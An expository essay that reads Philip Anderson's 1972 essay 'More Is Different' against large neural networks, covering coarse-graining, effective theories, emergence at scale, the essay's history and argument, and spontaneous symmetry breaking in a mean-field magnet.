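# Anderson's "More Is Different" and levels of description in large neural networks

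## Networks, scale and levels of description

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different," the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of simple parts require concepts and laws of their own, beyond the laws that govern the parts. People who write about artificial intelligence often apply the phrase to neural networks, the trainable programs behind today's chatbots and image recognizers. These networks have grown enormously over the past decade, and the larger ones can do things that the smaller ones could not. It is less clear whether explaining a network that has grown a thousandfold requires new terms, or whether it is the same thing with more parts.

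### The parts of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its basic element, the unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a number called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A unit with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and bias b outputs φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where φ is the nonlinear function. This output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and they stay fixed while a trained network runs, whereas the activations change with the network's input.

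A language model is a network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Most large language models contain attention heads, components that move information from one place in the text to another. For each token, a head computes how relevant each earlier token is and adds up information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. This lets a head carry information about the subject of a sentence forward to the place where the verb has to agree with it.

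Training begins with random weights and a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss by calculating how it would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifting all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces it. Training repeats this step a great many times, using the rule θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the list of all parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of its slopes and η sets the size of the step.

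The "scale" of a language model can mean its number of parameters, the size of its training dataset or the amount of computation used to train it. McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, lists all three as simple measures of size. They tend to grow together, but a developer who trains the same network on ten times as much text uses about ten times the computation without adding any parameters. The model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year, a rate that would produce a thousandfold increase in a little over four years.

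### One gas, two descriptions

Physicists have long studied systems with very many parts, and a gas is the simplest case. About four litres of air contain 10²³ molecules. A complete classical description lists the position and velocity of each one, six numbers per molecule, and uses Newton's laws to predict how they change. Nobody could write out this list, let alone solve the equations. David Tong's lecture notes, *The Fundamentals of Statistical Mechanics*, add that nobody would have much use for the answer. People want to know whether the gas is hot or what will happen if they squeeze it.

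For those questions, a second description uses the gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T. The ideal gas law connects them: PV = Nk_BT, where N is the number of molecules and k_B is a constant that converts temperature into energy. A level of description is a choice of variables together with rules for them. The list of molecules with Newton's laws is one level of description of the gas, and the three bulk quantities with the gas law are another.

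Coarse-graining moves from a lower level of description to a higher one by replacing many detailed variables with a few that summarize them. In a simple gas, temperature comes from the average squared speed of the molecules: k_BT = m⟨v²⟩/3, where m is the mass of a molecule. Pressure comes from averaging the force of the molecules hitting the walls, which gives P = Nm⟨v²⟩/(3V). Substituting the first formula into the second gives PV = Nk_BT, so here the higher-level law follows from the lower level. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, describes coarse-graining as a many-to-one map and compares it to lossy data compression. A vast number of molecular arrangements share a single temperature, so one cannot work back from the temperature to the arrangement the gas is in.

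An effective theory is a set of rules in the coarse-grained variables that predicts well without the lower-level details. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give an exact test for one. Suppose a piston slowly compresses a gas to half its volume at constant temperature. One way to find the new pressure is to coarse-grain first and then apply the higher-level rule, which gives double the old pressure. The other is to follow every molecule through the compression and coarse-grain only at the end. If both methods give the same result, at least approximately and within some stated range of conditions, the higher-level rules are an effective theory.

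Discarding information about a system usually ruins prediction. If we recorded the exact position and velocity of every second molecule and ignored the rest, we would keep half the information, far more than three bulk quantities contain, but our forecast would go wrong almost at once because the recorded molecules collide with unrecorded ones. Carroll and Parola therefore treat the existence of a working higher level as a special fact about a system.

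The temperature of a gas fluctuates, and Rizi notes that the relative size of the fluctuations is about 1/√N, where N is the number of molecules. This is roughly 30 percent for ten molecules, one percent for ten thousand, and about three parts in a trillion for 10²³. Temperature therefore becomes a good variable gradually as N grows, without a threshold.

When an effective theory works, its variables screen off the lower-level details, meaning that once the variables are known, the details don't improve the prediction. For example, if we know the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, a list of molecular positions doesn't help us forecast its pressure after compression. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) state this as a mathematical condition in *Software in the natural world*. A higher level is closed if the best forecast of its variables from the full microscopic history is no better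 than the best forecast from the past of those variables alone. In their example, a computer executes the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b, but not on the state of individual electrons in the transistors.

Whether one level of description screens off another always depends on the question. A gas's temperature, for example, does not help predict which molecule will next strike a given point on the wall.

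### Known rules, obscure results

Physicists had to infer the laws of molecules from experiments over a long time, but a researcher who studies a neural network has the corresponding laws from the start. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list the ingredients as the architecture (how the units connect), the data, the loss and the update rule. All are explicit, and the researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step of training. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write. They argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, because the ingredients interact in nonlinear ways across an enormous number of variables. They propose looking for laws about coarse aggregate quantities, an approach they call learning mechanics.

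In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognize objects. After training, what the network has learned is stored in millions of weights. The people who built it can print out every weight, but they still cannot explain why it classifies one picture as a cat and another as a dog, except by pointing to the arithmetic.

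Neural networks are an unusually clear case for Anderson's argument because every fact about their parts is recorded. An attempt to explain a brain from its cells may fail because some fact about cells is still undiscovered. If a similar attempt fails for a network, the explanation must be missing calculations or concepts.

There may not be a good higher level of description to find. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that there is, and they think a gas may be a poor guide. Its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. Their argument is about brains, but much of it applies to trained networks, where gradient descent adjusts each weight separately and the result depends on all the training data. They also doubt that knowledge of the world compresses well. Three rules are enough for unbeatable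 play at tic-tac-toe, although the game can run in 255,168 ways, but nobody has found a comparably short set for Go. Much of what people know about balloons, such as that they are rubber or foil and that clowns hold them, consists of particular facts that no general principle would yield.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, draw a similar distinction. In physics and chemistry, complex behavior arises from simple parts under simple rules. In brains, economies and language models, much of the structure comes from a complex environment, through adjustments to individual components. They hold that systems of the second kind can still have global properties that screen off the details, and they cite bird flocking among their examples.

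The objection from interchangeability seems to me weaker than it first appears. The transistors in the computer adding a and b are not interchangeable like gas molecules, because each has its own place in the circuit, and averaging over them would destroy the program. Yet the description in terms of a, b and c still screens them off. So the lack of interchangeable parts rules out simple averaging, but not other sorts of coarse-graining. The point about balloons is harder to answer, because even if an effective theory of how a network retrieves facts were short, a list of the facts would still be long.

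### Three claims in one slogan

The statement that "more is different" in neural networks may mean that a larger network behaves differently from a smaller one, that the difference appears suddenly as scale increases, or that explaining the larger network requires new concepts. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

Krakauer and colleagues cite figures for three-digit addition by language models of increasing size: 1 percent of answers correct with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion. The largest model clearly behaves differently. Whether the change was sudden is harder to tell, because the figures include no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold range over which the score may have climbed steadily. The scores also don't show whether explaining the largest model requires new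 concepts. It might have stored the answers to many more sums, or it might have acquired a procedure in which some internal quantity serves as the carried digit. "Carried digit" would be a useful term for explaining the network only in the second case, and a researcher would have to look inside the network to find out which is true.

In physics, an abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient for real novelty. The density of water drops abruptly when it boils, yet McKenzie counts liquid and gas as only quantitatively different, because a suitable path of temperatures and pressures leads from one to the other without a jump. Glasses and several other materials take on new properties through a smooth crossover. Software performance can also jump for ordinary reasons. Krakauer and colleagues observe that if a program works only when its last piece is in place, its performance will rise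 abruptly when that piece is added, and that this does not make the gain emergent.

Rizi explains that temperature becomes meaningful only for large numbers of particles, and calls language models' acquisition of multi-digit arithmetic at sufficient scale a "digital analogue". The two are alike only in that both require scale. Temperature is a variable in a theory of gases, and by Rizi's own formula it becomes well defined gradually as the number of particles grows. Skill at arithmetic is a behavior we would want a theory to explain.

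Krakauer and colleagues take Anderson's "different" to mean new coarse-grained variables and the rules that govern them, which need not appear abruptly. On that reading, the claim about concepts is central. To establish it for a language model, a researcher would have to find variables inside the network that explain or predict its behavior so well that also knowing the individual weights and activations would add nothing. If a larger model merely holds more of what the smaller one held, Krakauer and colleagues would call it a case of "more is more".

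Emergence can also refer to two different comparisons. McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and its individual parts lack. The definition common in work on language models, which McKenzie quotes, instead compares large models with small ones. In a gas, going from ten molecules to ten thousand turns temperature from a rough notion into a usable variable. Going from four litres to four thousand is also a thousandfold increase, but it requires no new concepts because the smaller volume already needed the same ones. Similarly, a network with a million weights may already be too large to describe usefully in terms of its weights. Researchers therefore have to ask separately whether any trained network needs terms above the level of its weights and whether a larger network needs different terms from a smaller one.

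Changes in behavior and sudden jumps can still help answer this question. A description of the smaller network may be unable to explain a new ability, and a jump, if it is real, suggests the scale at which to look for a reorganization inside the network.

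## What Anderson argued in 1972

Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) takes up less than four pages of *Science* and grew out of a lecture he gave in California in 1967. Anderson was then a theorist of solids at Bell Telephone Laboratories and a visiting professor at Cambridge. He set out to determine which scientists are doing fundamental research. The essay mentions computers only in passing and does not mention neural networks.

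### Intensive and extensive research

Victor Weisskopf, a nuclear theorist, had divided research into "intensive" research, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" research, which explains phenomena using known laws. He counted high-energy physics and a good part of nuclear physics as intensive, and solid-state physics, plasma physics and perhaps biology as extensive.

From there, it is easy to conclude that if everything obeys the same fundamental laws, only the people working on those laws are studying anything fundamental. Anderson wanted to oppose this conclusion. He wrote that in practice it would limit fundamental research to some astrophysicists, some particle physicists, some logicians and other mathematicians, and few others. He had recently heard a leader in materials science quote Weisskopf's passage at a meeting on "fundamental problems in condensed matter physics" and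 urge the audience to accept that there were few or no such problems. The speaker said that only extensive science remained, which he seemed to equate with device engineering.

Weisskopf had been more even-handed. His passage comes from Oppenheimer, Bethe and colleagues' *Nature of Matter* (1965), a collection in which about thirty theorists made the case for a new particle accelerator. He warned there that neglecting any part of the scientific front would be dangerous, and he wanted both kinds of research to have equal standing. Two years later, in *Nuclear Structure And Modern Research*, he described "intensivists" and "extensivists" as two extreme camps and declined to take a side. Hans Bethe's contribution to the 1965 collection is closer to the view Anderson attacked. Bethe wrote that solid-state theory was still fruitful but hardly deepened our understanding of nature. He thought particle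 physics deepened it more than any other field and therefore deserved the most support, though not at the expense of other fields.

According to Zangwill (2022), in *Philip Anderson*, high-energy physicists had for decades justified the large sums they needed for accelerators by calling their field "fundamental". The historian Joseph D. Martin reports in *Fundamental Disputations* that in 1970 the US government spent about four times as much on particle physics as on basic solid-state research, although the American Physical Society's solid-state division was more than twice the size of its division for particles and fields. From 1957 to 1967 the National Academy of Sciences admitted six solid-state physicists and 27 nuclear and particle physicists. Anderson later said that the essay came from "a buildup of resentment and discontent" in himself and his colleagues, but he did not think this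 made it any less sound.

Solid-state physicists could already reply to particle physicists with an argument from Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In 1964 he had proposed that a field has more scientific merit the more it contributes to neighboring fields, and he rated particle physics poorly by that measure. Martin points out that Anderson did not use this argument. Anderson agreed with the particle physicists that some knowledge is fundamental in itself, whatever its uses, but disagreed with them about where to find it.

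### The argument in four steps

Anderson's argument runs as follows:

1. Reductionism is true. All ordinary matter, including our minds and bodies, obeys one set of fundamental laws, and physicists know those laws well except under extreme conditions. "We must all start with reductionism, which I fully accept," he wrote.
2. Reductionism does not entail what he called the constructionist hypothesis, the view that someone who knows the fundamental laws can "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe".
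3. Scale and complexity defeat reconstruction. One cannot understand a large, complex aggregate of particles by simple extrapolation from the properties of a few, because entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity.
4. Each level therefore needs new laws and concepts, and the research that finds them is as fundamental as any other.

Some readers have nevertheless thought that Anderson opposed reductionism. Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, give the example of George Ellis, who appears to read the essay that way in a book on physics and the mind and misquotes it on the same page.

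Reduction starts with a known phenomenon and finds the laws that account for it, whereas construction means deriving the phenomenon from the laws without knowing it in advance. Deriving the gas law from the motion of molecules falls short of construction, because whoever does it already knows which averages to take. People measured pressure and temperature long before they had a theory of molecules. A true constructionist would have to pick those two quantities out of the motions of 10²³ molecules without that hint.

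Anderson's point that reductionism does not entail constructionism is hard to dispute, but a particle physicist could accept it and reply that deriving chemistry from physics is merely tedious. Anderson's case therefore depends mostly on his claim that scale and complexity prevent such reconstruction. He spent the middle of the essay on this claim, with examples that include the ammonia molecule, crystals and superconductors. Martin notes that Anderson stopped short of saying that nobody could derive higher-level laws even in principle.

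The shape of the atomic nucleus shows what Anderson meant by new concepts. Until about 1950, nuclear physicists thought of the nucleus as a featureless little ball. Then they realized that it can be shaped like a football or a plate, which affects how it reacts and which energies it can absorb. The idea involved no new fundamental law, and Anderson thought it would have been extremely difficult to derive from the laws physicists already had. He called it "simply an inspiration", helped by everyday intuition, and considered it as fundamental as much of what people called intensive research.

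### The ladder of sciences

Anderson arranged the sciences in a rough order, in which the basic things that each science studies obey the laws of the science below it. Particle physics is at the bottom. The physics of solids and other systems of many particles comes next, and chemistry rests on that. Above chemistry are the biology of molecules and then the biology of cells. Further up, psychology rests on physiology, and the study of societies rests on psychology. The molecules that molecular biologists study, for example, obey the laws of chemistry. But "Psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry," he wrote. He argued that finding the laws and concepts of one science takes as much inspiration and creativity as finding those of the science below it.

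Anderson also applied the ladder to biology. He recalled that the discoverer of the positron had said "the rest is chemistry", and he thought that particle physicists might have outgrown this kind of arrogance but that some molecular biologists had not. They seemed to him determined to reduce everything about human beings to chemistry, from the common cold to mental disease and the religious instinct. He replied that there are more levels of organization between DNA and human behavior than between DNA and quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, and that each level can require "a whole new conceptual structure". Zangwill writes that the essay found an audience among physiologists and ecologists who felt that molecular biologists had pushed them aside.

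Each level in Anderson's hierarchy consists of wholes made from the parts at the level below. In a neural network, a step up would be from the weights to whatever larger structures they form. A network with a hundred times as many weights as another is not a level higher, because both consist of the same kind of unit.

### Synthesis and analysis

Near the end of the essay, Anderson called the relationship between a system and its parts "intellectually a one-way street". He expected synthesis, which works up from the parts to the system, to be "all but impossible", but wrote that analysis, which works down from the system to its parts, "may be not only possible but fruitful in all kinds of ways". People who cite the essay against studying the parts of a system overlook this passage.

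One of his two examples was the Josephson effect. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, and physicists describe its superconducting electrons with a single wave, which has a phase (the point it has reached in its cycle). In 1961–62 Brian Josephson, a graduate student at Cambridge, took a course in which Anderson taught superconductivity and broken symmetry. Josephson then predicted that a current would flow between two superconductors through an insulating layer about a nanometer thick, even without a voltage. According to Chandra, Coleman and Yu's *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025), the current is proportional to sin δ, where δ is the difference between the phases of the two superconductors, so no current flows if the phases match.

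The prediction puzzled many physicists, who believed that the phase of a quantum wave could have no observable consequences. John Bardeen, one of the three physicists who developed the standard theory of superconductivity, at first opposed it. In January 1963 the experimenter John Rowell, who was working with Anderson at Bell Labs, observed the current. Chandra and colleagues add that devices based on the effect now detect the magnetic fields of electric currents in the brain.

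Anderson thought that Josephson would probably not have found the effect without an understanding of broken symmetry in superconductors. Physicists had reached that understanding by analysis. They had known about superconducting metals for decades before they worked out how the electrons produce the lack of resistance. In doing so, they also learned to take the phase seriously, and Josephson could use the phase to predict something new about the whole material without following individual electrons.

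Genetics is a clearer case of reduction. Biologists studied heredity before they knew its chemistry, and Anderson wrote that tracing it to biochemistry and biophysics had given biology "a whole new aspect" and would have "untold consequences". He objected to an article by the Cambridge physicist Brian Pippard, who had advised scientists to "cultivate our own valley" and not build roads over the mountains between the sciences. Anderson thought such roads were often the quickest shortcut to another part of one's own science, although nobody could see them from within a single science.

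Pippard had also helped provoke Anderson's views. Martin recounts that Pippard told a conference in 1960 that solid-state physicists would run out of pure physics within ten years and should turn to applications. This forecast is wrong if every level of complexity needs its own concepts, because solving an old problem such as superconductivity still leaves new ones at the next level.

For a neural network, synthesis would mean predicting what it will learn to do from its architecture, its data and its update rule. Analysis would mean taking a trained network that can already do something, such as add three-digit numbers, and working out how its weights produce the answers. Anderson was pessimistic only about synthesis. If his remarks about genes and superconductors carry over to networks, they are a reason to attempt analysis.

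### Limits that Anderson set

Nearly everything Anderson discussed obeys the same electrodynamics and quantum theory, whatever its size. He told his readers that he did not mean the change in fundamental laws between scales, such as physicists' use of general relativity for the cosmos and quantum mechanics for the atom. Neural networks easily meet the condition that the basic rules stay the same at every size, because a unit works the same way in a very large network as in a tiny one.

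Anderson was much less confident about life and society, and called his remarks on them speculative. He suggested that the next stage after crystals might be structures that are regular but carry information, such as DNA or a line of type. Living things also seem to depend on regular pulses in time. Beyond that might come specialization of function, though he described adding this idea as piling "speculation on speculation". He then conceded that there might be "no useful parallel" between how complexity appears in simple physical systems and how it appears in biological and cultural ones, except for the one-way relationship between a system and its parts.

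Anderson's theory was that differences of quantity turn into differences of quality through broken symmetry, but he was confident of this only for inanimate matter. Beyond physics and chemistry, he was prepared to generalize only the claim that taking a system apart is easier than building it up from its laws. The idea that neural networks break symmetries as crystals do therefore needs separate evidence.

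The word "emergence" does not appear in the essay, as Chandra and colleagues observe, although many people now associate the two. In *Fifty years of More is different*, Strogatz, Walker and colleagues credited Anderson with crystallizing the idea.

Anderson ended with what he called two examples from economics. One was Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. The other was a conversation he placed in Paris in the 1920s, in which Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Hemingway answers that yes, they have more money. For Anderson's purposes both men are right, because the rich differ from other people only in how much money they have, and the amount is enough to make them different.

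### How he restated the thesis

Nearly twenty years later, in his *Physics Today* column *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) called the essay one of the "early manifestos" of a movement to explain how complexity develops out of simplicity. This time he used the language of emergence, writing that a large collection of simple objects can lose its own symmetry and that of the forces governing it, and exhibit the "emergent property" of a new symmetry. He also added other routes to complexity, such as disorder, which can give a material properties completely unlike those of a regular material with a few impurities.

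Anderson mentions neural networks in the column's opening lines, among the "strange fields" whose job applicants university departments did not know how to judge. He welcomed the new science of complexity but worried that it might go the way of General Systems Theory, which he considered a premature and lightweight attempt at an overall structure. He wanted specific mechanisms that researchers could test. Sometimes a mechanism would apply in two subjects, but he did not think anyone should force the connection.

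Physicists were still arguing over the word "fundamental." Marvin Goldberger and Wolfgang Panofsky had written in *The New York Times* that other branches of physics apply fundamental laws known since the 1920s, while particle physics searches for such laws. Anderson asked what broken symmetry was, if not fundamental.

In an interview with Matthews (2012), *Questions and answers with Philip W. Anderson*, Anderson described the essay as an attack on "naive reductionist philosophy", by which he meant the belief that science's most significant task is to find the underlying laws. He explained that "more" in the title refers to a change of scale, and "different" to the conceptually new phenomena that arise from a simpler substructure. He said he had thought of the essay as merely a personal "letting off of steam" until an eminent scientist told him at dinner some thirty years later, "You know,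 you changed my life."

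## How large systems break symmetry

Anderson used symmetry to explain how more becomes different. A symmetry is a change that leaves something looking the same, such as turning a plain ball or reflecting a square in a mirror. Physical laws also have symmetries. For example, the equations for atoms are the same in every direction. Anderson argued that a small system must share the symmetries of its laws, but a very large one usually settles into a state with less symmetry. He led up to this argument with a series of molecules.

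### From ammonia to crystals

Chemists describe ammonia as a pyramid, with one nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogens. The nitrogen is slightly negative and the hydrogens slightly positive, so the pyramid has an electric dipole, meaning a negative end and a positive end. This puzzled Anderson as a graduate student, because his nuclear physics professor was teaching him that nothing has an electric dipole.

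The professor had specified that no stationary state, meaning one that stays the same over time, has a dipole moment. The same laws apply to the ammonia pyramid and its inverse, and quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to tunnel through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side, even without enough energy to push through. The molecule turns inside out about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second. Its stationary state is an equal combination of both pyramids, so their dipoles cancel.

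Anderson then turned to heavier molecules. He greatly overestimated how fast hydrogen phosphide, PH₃, inverts, putting it at a tenth of ammonia's rate. Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, report that experimenters have looked for signs of the inversion for more than 80 years without finding any. They calculate that the molecule inverts about three times per second or less, some ten billion times slower than ammonia.

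The correction makes the slowdown larger, but the number of atoms does not explain it, because ammonia and phosphine both have four. Sousa-Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to phosphine's larger mass and to a much higher and wider energy barrier. Anderson's next example, phosphorus trifluoride (PF₃), also has four atoms. In theory it should invert, but nobody had observed it doing so at a measurable rate.

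A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and Anderson wrote that at this size it no longer makes sense to expect an inversion. Living things make sugar molecules of only one handedness, and these never switch, either by tunneling or through heat at normal temperatures. A chemist who makes sugar from simpler ingredients near thermal equilibrium gets equal numbers of left- and right-handed molecules, so the population as a whole still has mirror symmetry even though each molecule lacks it.

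Whether a molecule has a definite shape also depends on its surroundings. According to *Consistent histories for tunneling molecules subject to collisional decoherence* (2012), ammonia itself adopts a definite pyramidal shape when the gas pressure is high enough. One proposed explanation is that the dipoles of neighboring molecules interact.

In many crystals, every repeating cell has a dipole, and all the dipoles point the same way. The reverse arrangement has exactly the same energy, but the crystal is so large that neither heat nor tunneling could turn one into the other within the age of the universe. The positions of the atoms break a symmetry too. The laws of physics are the same at every point in space, and so is a liquid on average, but a crystal looks the same only after a shift by a whole number of cells. Ellis (2020), in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, quotes a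 later passage in which Anderson insisted for this reason that a crystal is less symmetric than the fluid it formed from, however regular it looks.

The football-shaped nucleus falls between molecules and crystals. Anderson pointed out that three, four or ten particles whirling around each other do not define a rotating football. The shape is exactly defined only in the limit where the number of particles goes to infinity. Physicists work out which energies a large football-shaped body could absorb, then recognize a blurred version of that pattern in a real nucleus. Anderson thought that nobody could derive this pattern from the fundamental laws alone, even with a computer, because they would have to solve the problem exactly for infinitely many particles and then apply the solution to a real nucleus.

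Superconductivity was Anderson's most spectacular example. Physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had all the laws they needed, because the symmetry that superconductors break is very hard to visualize. The delay shows how difficult the derivation was, but physicists did eventually succeed, so it doesn't show that such derivations are impossible.

### A magnet that chooses a direction

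Spontaneous symmetry breaking occurs when a system settles into a state less symmetric than the rules that govern it. Fraser (2016), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Systems*, contrasts it with explicit breaking, in which the rules favor one outcome. If a piece of hot iron cools next to a bar magnet, the iron's magnetization lines up with the bar, and the symmetry breaking is explicit. If the iron magnetizes with nothing nearby to favor a direction, the symmetry breaking is spontaneous.

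A simple model, the mean-field magnet, shows how this can happen. It consists of N spins, tiny magnets that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Their average, the magnetization m, is 1 if all point up and 0 if half do. Neighboring spins in iron tend to align. The model simplifies this by having every spin respond equally to the average of all the others. Its rules are symmetric because reversing every spin at once leaves the energy unchanged.

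Heat works against alignment. If we choose units in which the strength of the alignment is 1, a spin surrounded by magnetization m at temperature T points up with probability e^(m/T)/(e^(m/T) + e^(−m/T)). Its average value is then tanh(m/T), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. All the spins are in the same situation, so this average must equal the magnetization we started with:

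m = tanh(m/T)

One solution is always m = 0, since tanh(0) = 0. Above T = 1, tanh(m/T) is smaller than m for every positive m, so there is no positive solution. Below T = 1, tanh(m/T) is larger than m when m is small, because it is then close to m/T. But it can never exceed 1, so the two are equal at some positive m. By symmetry, there is a matching negative solution. These nonzero solutions are about ±0.53 at T = 0.9 and about ±0.96 at T = 0.5.

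Zero is still a solution below T = 1, but it is unstable. Suppose that at T = 0.5 a chance fluctuation gives the magnet a magnetization of 0.01. Each spin then has an average value of tanh(0.02), or about 0.02, which doubles the magnetization. This pulls on the spins twice as hard, and the process continues until the magnetization reaches 0.96. A fluctuation to −0.01 would have ended at −0.96, so the sign of the magnetization depends on chance, although the rules determine its size.

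The magnetization m is the order parameter, a quantity that is zero in the symmetric state and nonzero once the symmetry is broken. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity we vary to drive the change. The change between the two states at T = 1 is a phase transition. It is continuous because m grows from zero without a jump, but the growth is steep. Just below T = 1, m is roughly √(3(1 − T)), so cooling to one percent below the transition produces a magnetization of 0.17. Real magnets follow a different curve close to the transition because the model ignores local fluctuations.

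### Why a finite magnet eventually flips

The equation for m is exact only for infinitely many spins. In a finite magnet, random spin flips can take the magnetization from 0.96 through zero to −0.96. We can estimate how long this takes by comparing how often the magnet has each magnetization.

Two things determine the probability of a magnetization m. One is the number of ways to arrange the spins to produce it, which is roughly e^(Ns), where s is the entropy per spin. The other is a factor e^(Nm²/2T), which favors aligned states because they have lower energy. Multiplying them gives

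P(m) ∝ e^(N[s + m²/2T])

At T = 0.5 and m = 0, the entropy per spin is 0.69 and the energy term is zero, so the bracket is 0.69. At m = 0.96, far fewer arrangements are possible, so the entropy is only 0.10, but the energy term is 0.92, which brings the bracket to 1.02. The magnetized state is therefore more probable than the unmagnetized one by a factor of about e^(0.33N). A graph of P(m) has two humps, one at each magnetized state, with a valley between them that deepens as N grows.

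If the spins reverse one at a time, the magnet has to cross this valley to flip, so the waiting time also grows roughly as e^(0.33N). Suppose it gets a new chance to cross every trillionth of a second. With 100 spins, it would flip every two or three minutes. With 200, it would take about 700 million years, and with a few more, longer than the age of the universe. Even a speck of iron has far more atoms than these examples have spins.

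According to *Mixing Phases and Metastability for the Glauber Dynamics* (2024), Griffiths, Weng and Langer showed in 1966 that below the transition, the time a magnet takes to reverse its magnetization grows exponentially with the number of spins, N. *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2008) explains that above the transition, the magnet's state stops depending on its starting state after a number of single-spin updates proportional to N log N. *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2007) proves that below the transition, a magnet confined to one sign of magnetization settles about as quickly. A cold magnet therefore quickly loses the details of its starting arrangement of spins while staying up or down for an extremely long time.

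This separation of times gives the magnet a simple higher-level description. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Sharp mixing time asymptotics of Glauber dynamics for the Curie-Weiss-Potts model*, studied a related magnet whose spins can each take several values, with one ordered state for each value. They found that over long times its behavior reduces to random jumps between the ordered states. It can then be described by one variable with a few possible values, which records the current ordered state, instead of the full list of spins.

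How fast the waiting time grows depends on how the spins interact. Fraser reports that in a two-dimensional magnet where only neighbors interact, it grows as an exponential of √N instead of N. Such a magnet can flip by growing a patch of reversed spins, which takes energy only along the patch's boundary, and that boundary is about √N spins long when it crosses the magnet. The wait is still immense for a magnet of everyday size.

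The transition also becomes sharper as N grows. At T = 0.9, a magnet of 100 spins is only two or three times as likely to have a magnetization of 0.53 as one of zero, so it wanders between up and down and hardly counts as ordered. With 10,000 spins, the ratio is about 10³⁵. Above the transition, at T = 1.1, random fluctuations typically give 100 spins a magnetization of about 0.25, up or down, but give 10,000 spins only 0.03. The range of temperatures over which the magnet changes from ordered to disordered narrows as N grows, but disappears completely only when N is infinite.

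### Rigidity and sound

Once a symmetry has broken, the parts of a system hold fixed relationships to each other. If you push one end of a crystal, the other end moves too, because the atoms keep their places in the lattice. Anderson described this rigidity as a consequence of broken symmetry and extended the idea to superconductors, where the electrons hold a fixed relationship even though they flow. Rigidity hardly seems to need explaining because we are so used to solids, but Anderson imagined that an intelligent gaseous being on Jupiter might find an ordinary crystal more baffling than superfluid helium.

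Broken symmetry also produces slow waves. Moving a whole crystal slightly takes no energy, since the laws of physics are the same at every position. If the displacement instead varies gently from place to place, each atom is only slightly out of line with its neighbors, so the pattern takes little energy. It travels through the crystal as a sound wave, an example of what physicists call a Goldstone mode. The longer the wavelength of a Goldstone mode, the less energy it needs, with no minimum, as *A Quantum Field Theory of Representation Learning* (2019) explains in applying the idea to machine learning. Magnets whose spins can point in any direction also have Goldstone modes, called magnons.

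A row of compass needles illustrates why long waves take little energy. Turning one needle away from its neighbor takes energy that grows with the square of the angle between them. Suppose the first needle points north, the last points east, and the 90-degree turn is spread evenly along the row. With 10 steps from first to last, neighboring needles differ by 9 degrees. With 100 steps, they differ by 0.9 degrees, so each pair takes a hundredth as much energy. The longer row has ten times as many pairs, so the total energy is a tenth as much.

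Goldstone modes require a continuous symmetry, one whose transformations can be arbitrarily small. The mean-field magnet above has no Goldstone modes because its spins can point only up or down, with no directions in between.

### Whether the limit must be infinite

Anderson held that it is "not only convenient but essential" to treat large systems as undergoing mathematically sharp transitions. Yet real magnets are finite, and no finite magnet can have a mathematically sharp transition. All its average properties come from a sum of exponentials, one for each of the 2^N arrangements of its spins, and this finite sum changes smoothly with temperature. But thermodynamics represents a phase transition as a jump or a kink, and physicists took some time to accept that they needed infinite systems to get one. *Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011) reports that Hendrik Kramers put the matter to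 a vote at a meeting in 1937.

The philosopher Robert Batterman argues in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (2004) that although real systems are finite, we need the idealization of infinite ones "in a very strong sense" to understand them. He considers the difference between phases a genuine physical discontinuity, so a faithful description of it needs a curve with a kink, and a smooth curve stays smooth however steep it gets. He compares it to water dripping from a tap. When a drop breaks off, one body of water becomes two, and the equations of fluid flow have a singularity at that moment, although the water consists of finitely many molecules.

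Batterman also observes that the order of the two limits matters. The kink appears only if N goes to infinity before the temperature approaches the transition. While N is finite, there is no kink, however large N is. He concludes that the infinite case differs in kind from large finite systems, which do not approximate it in the relevant sense.

Butterfield agrees that a strict singularity requires the limit, but denies that the limit is physically real. He considers a magnet below its transition temperature as an outside magnetic field goes from pointing down to pointing up. The average magnetization changes from negative to positive, more steeply as N grows. For the mean-field magnet, the slope at zero field is approximately Nm²/T, where m is the magnetization of one hump. With ten times as many spins, the same reversal happens over a tenth of the field range. Butterfield thinks this steepening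 at finite N is the real phenomenon, and that it is already new compared with the behavior of a few spins.

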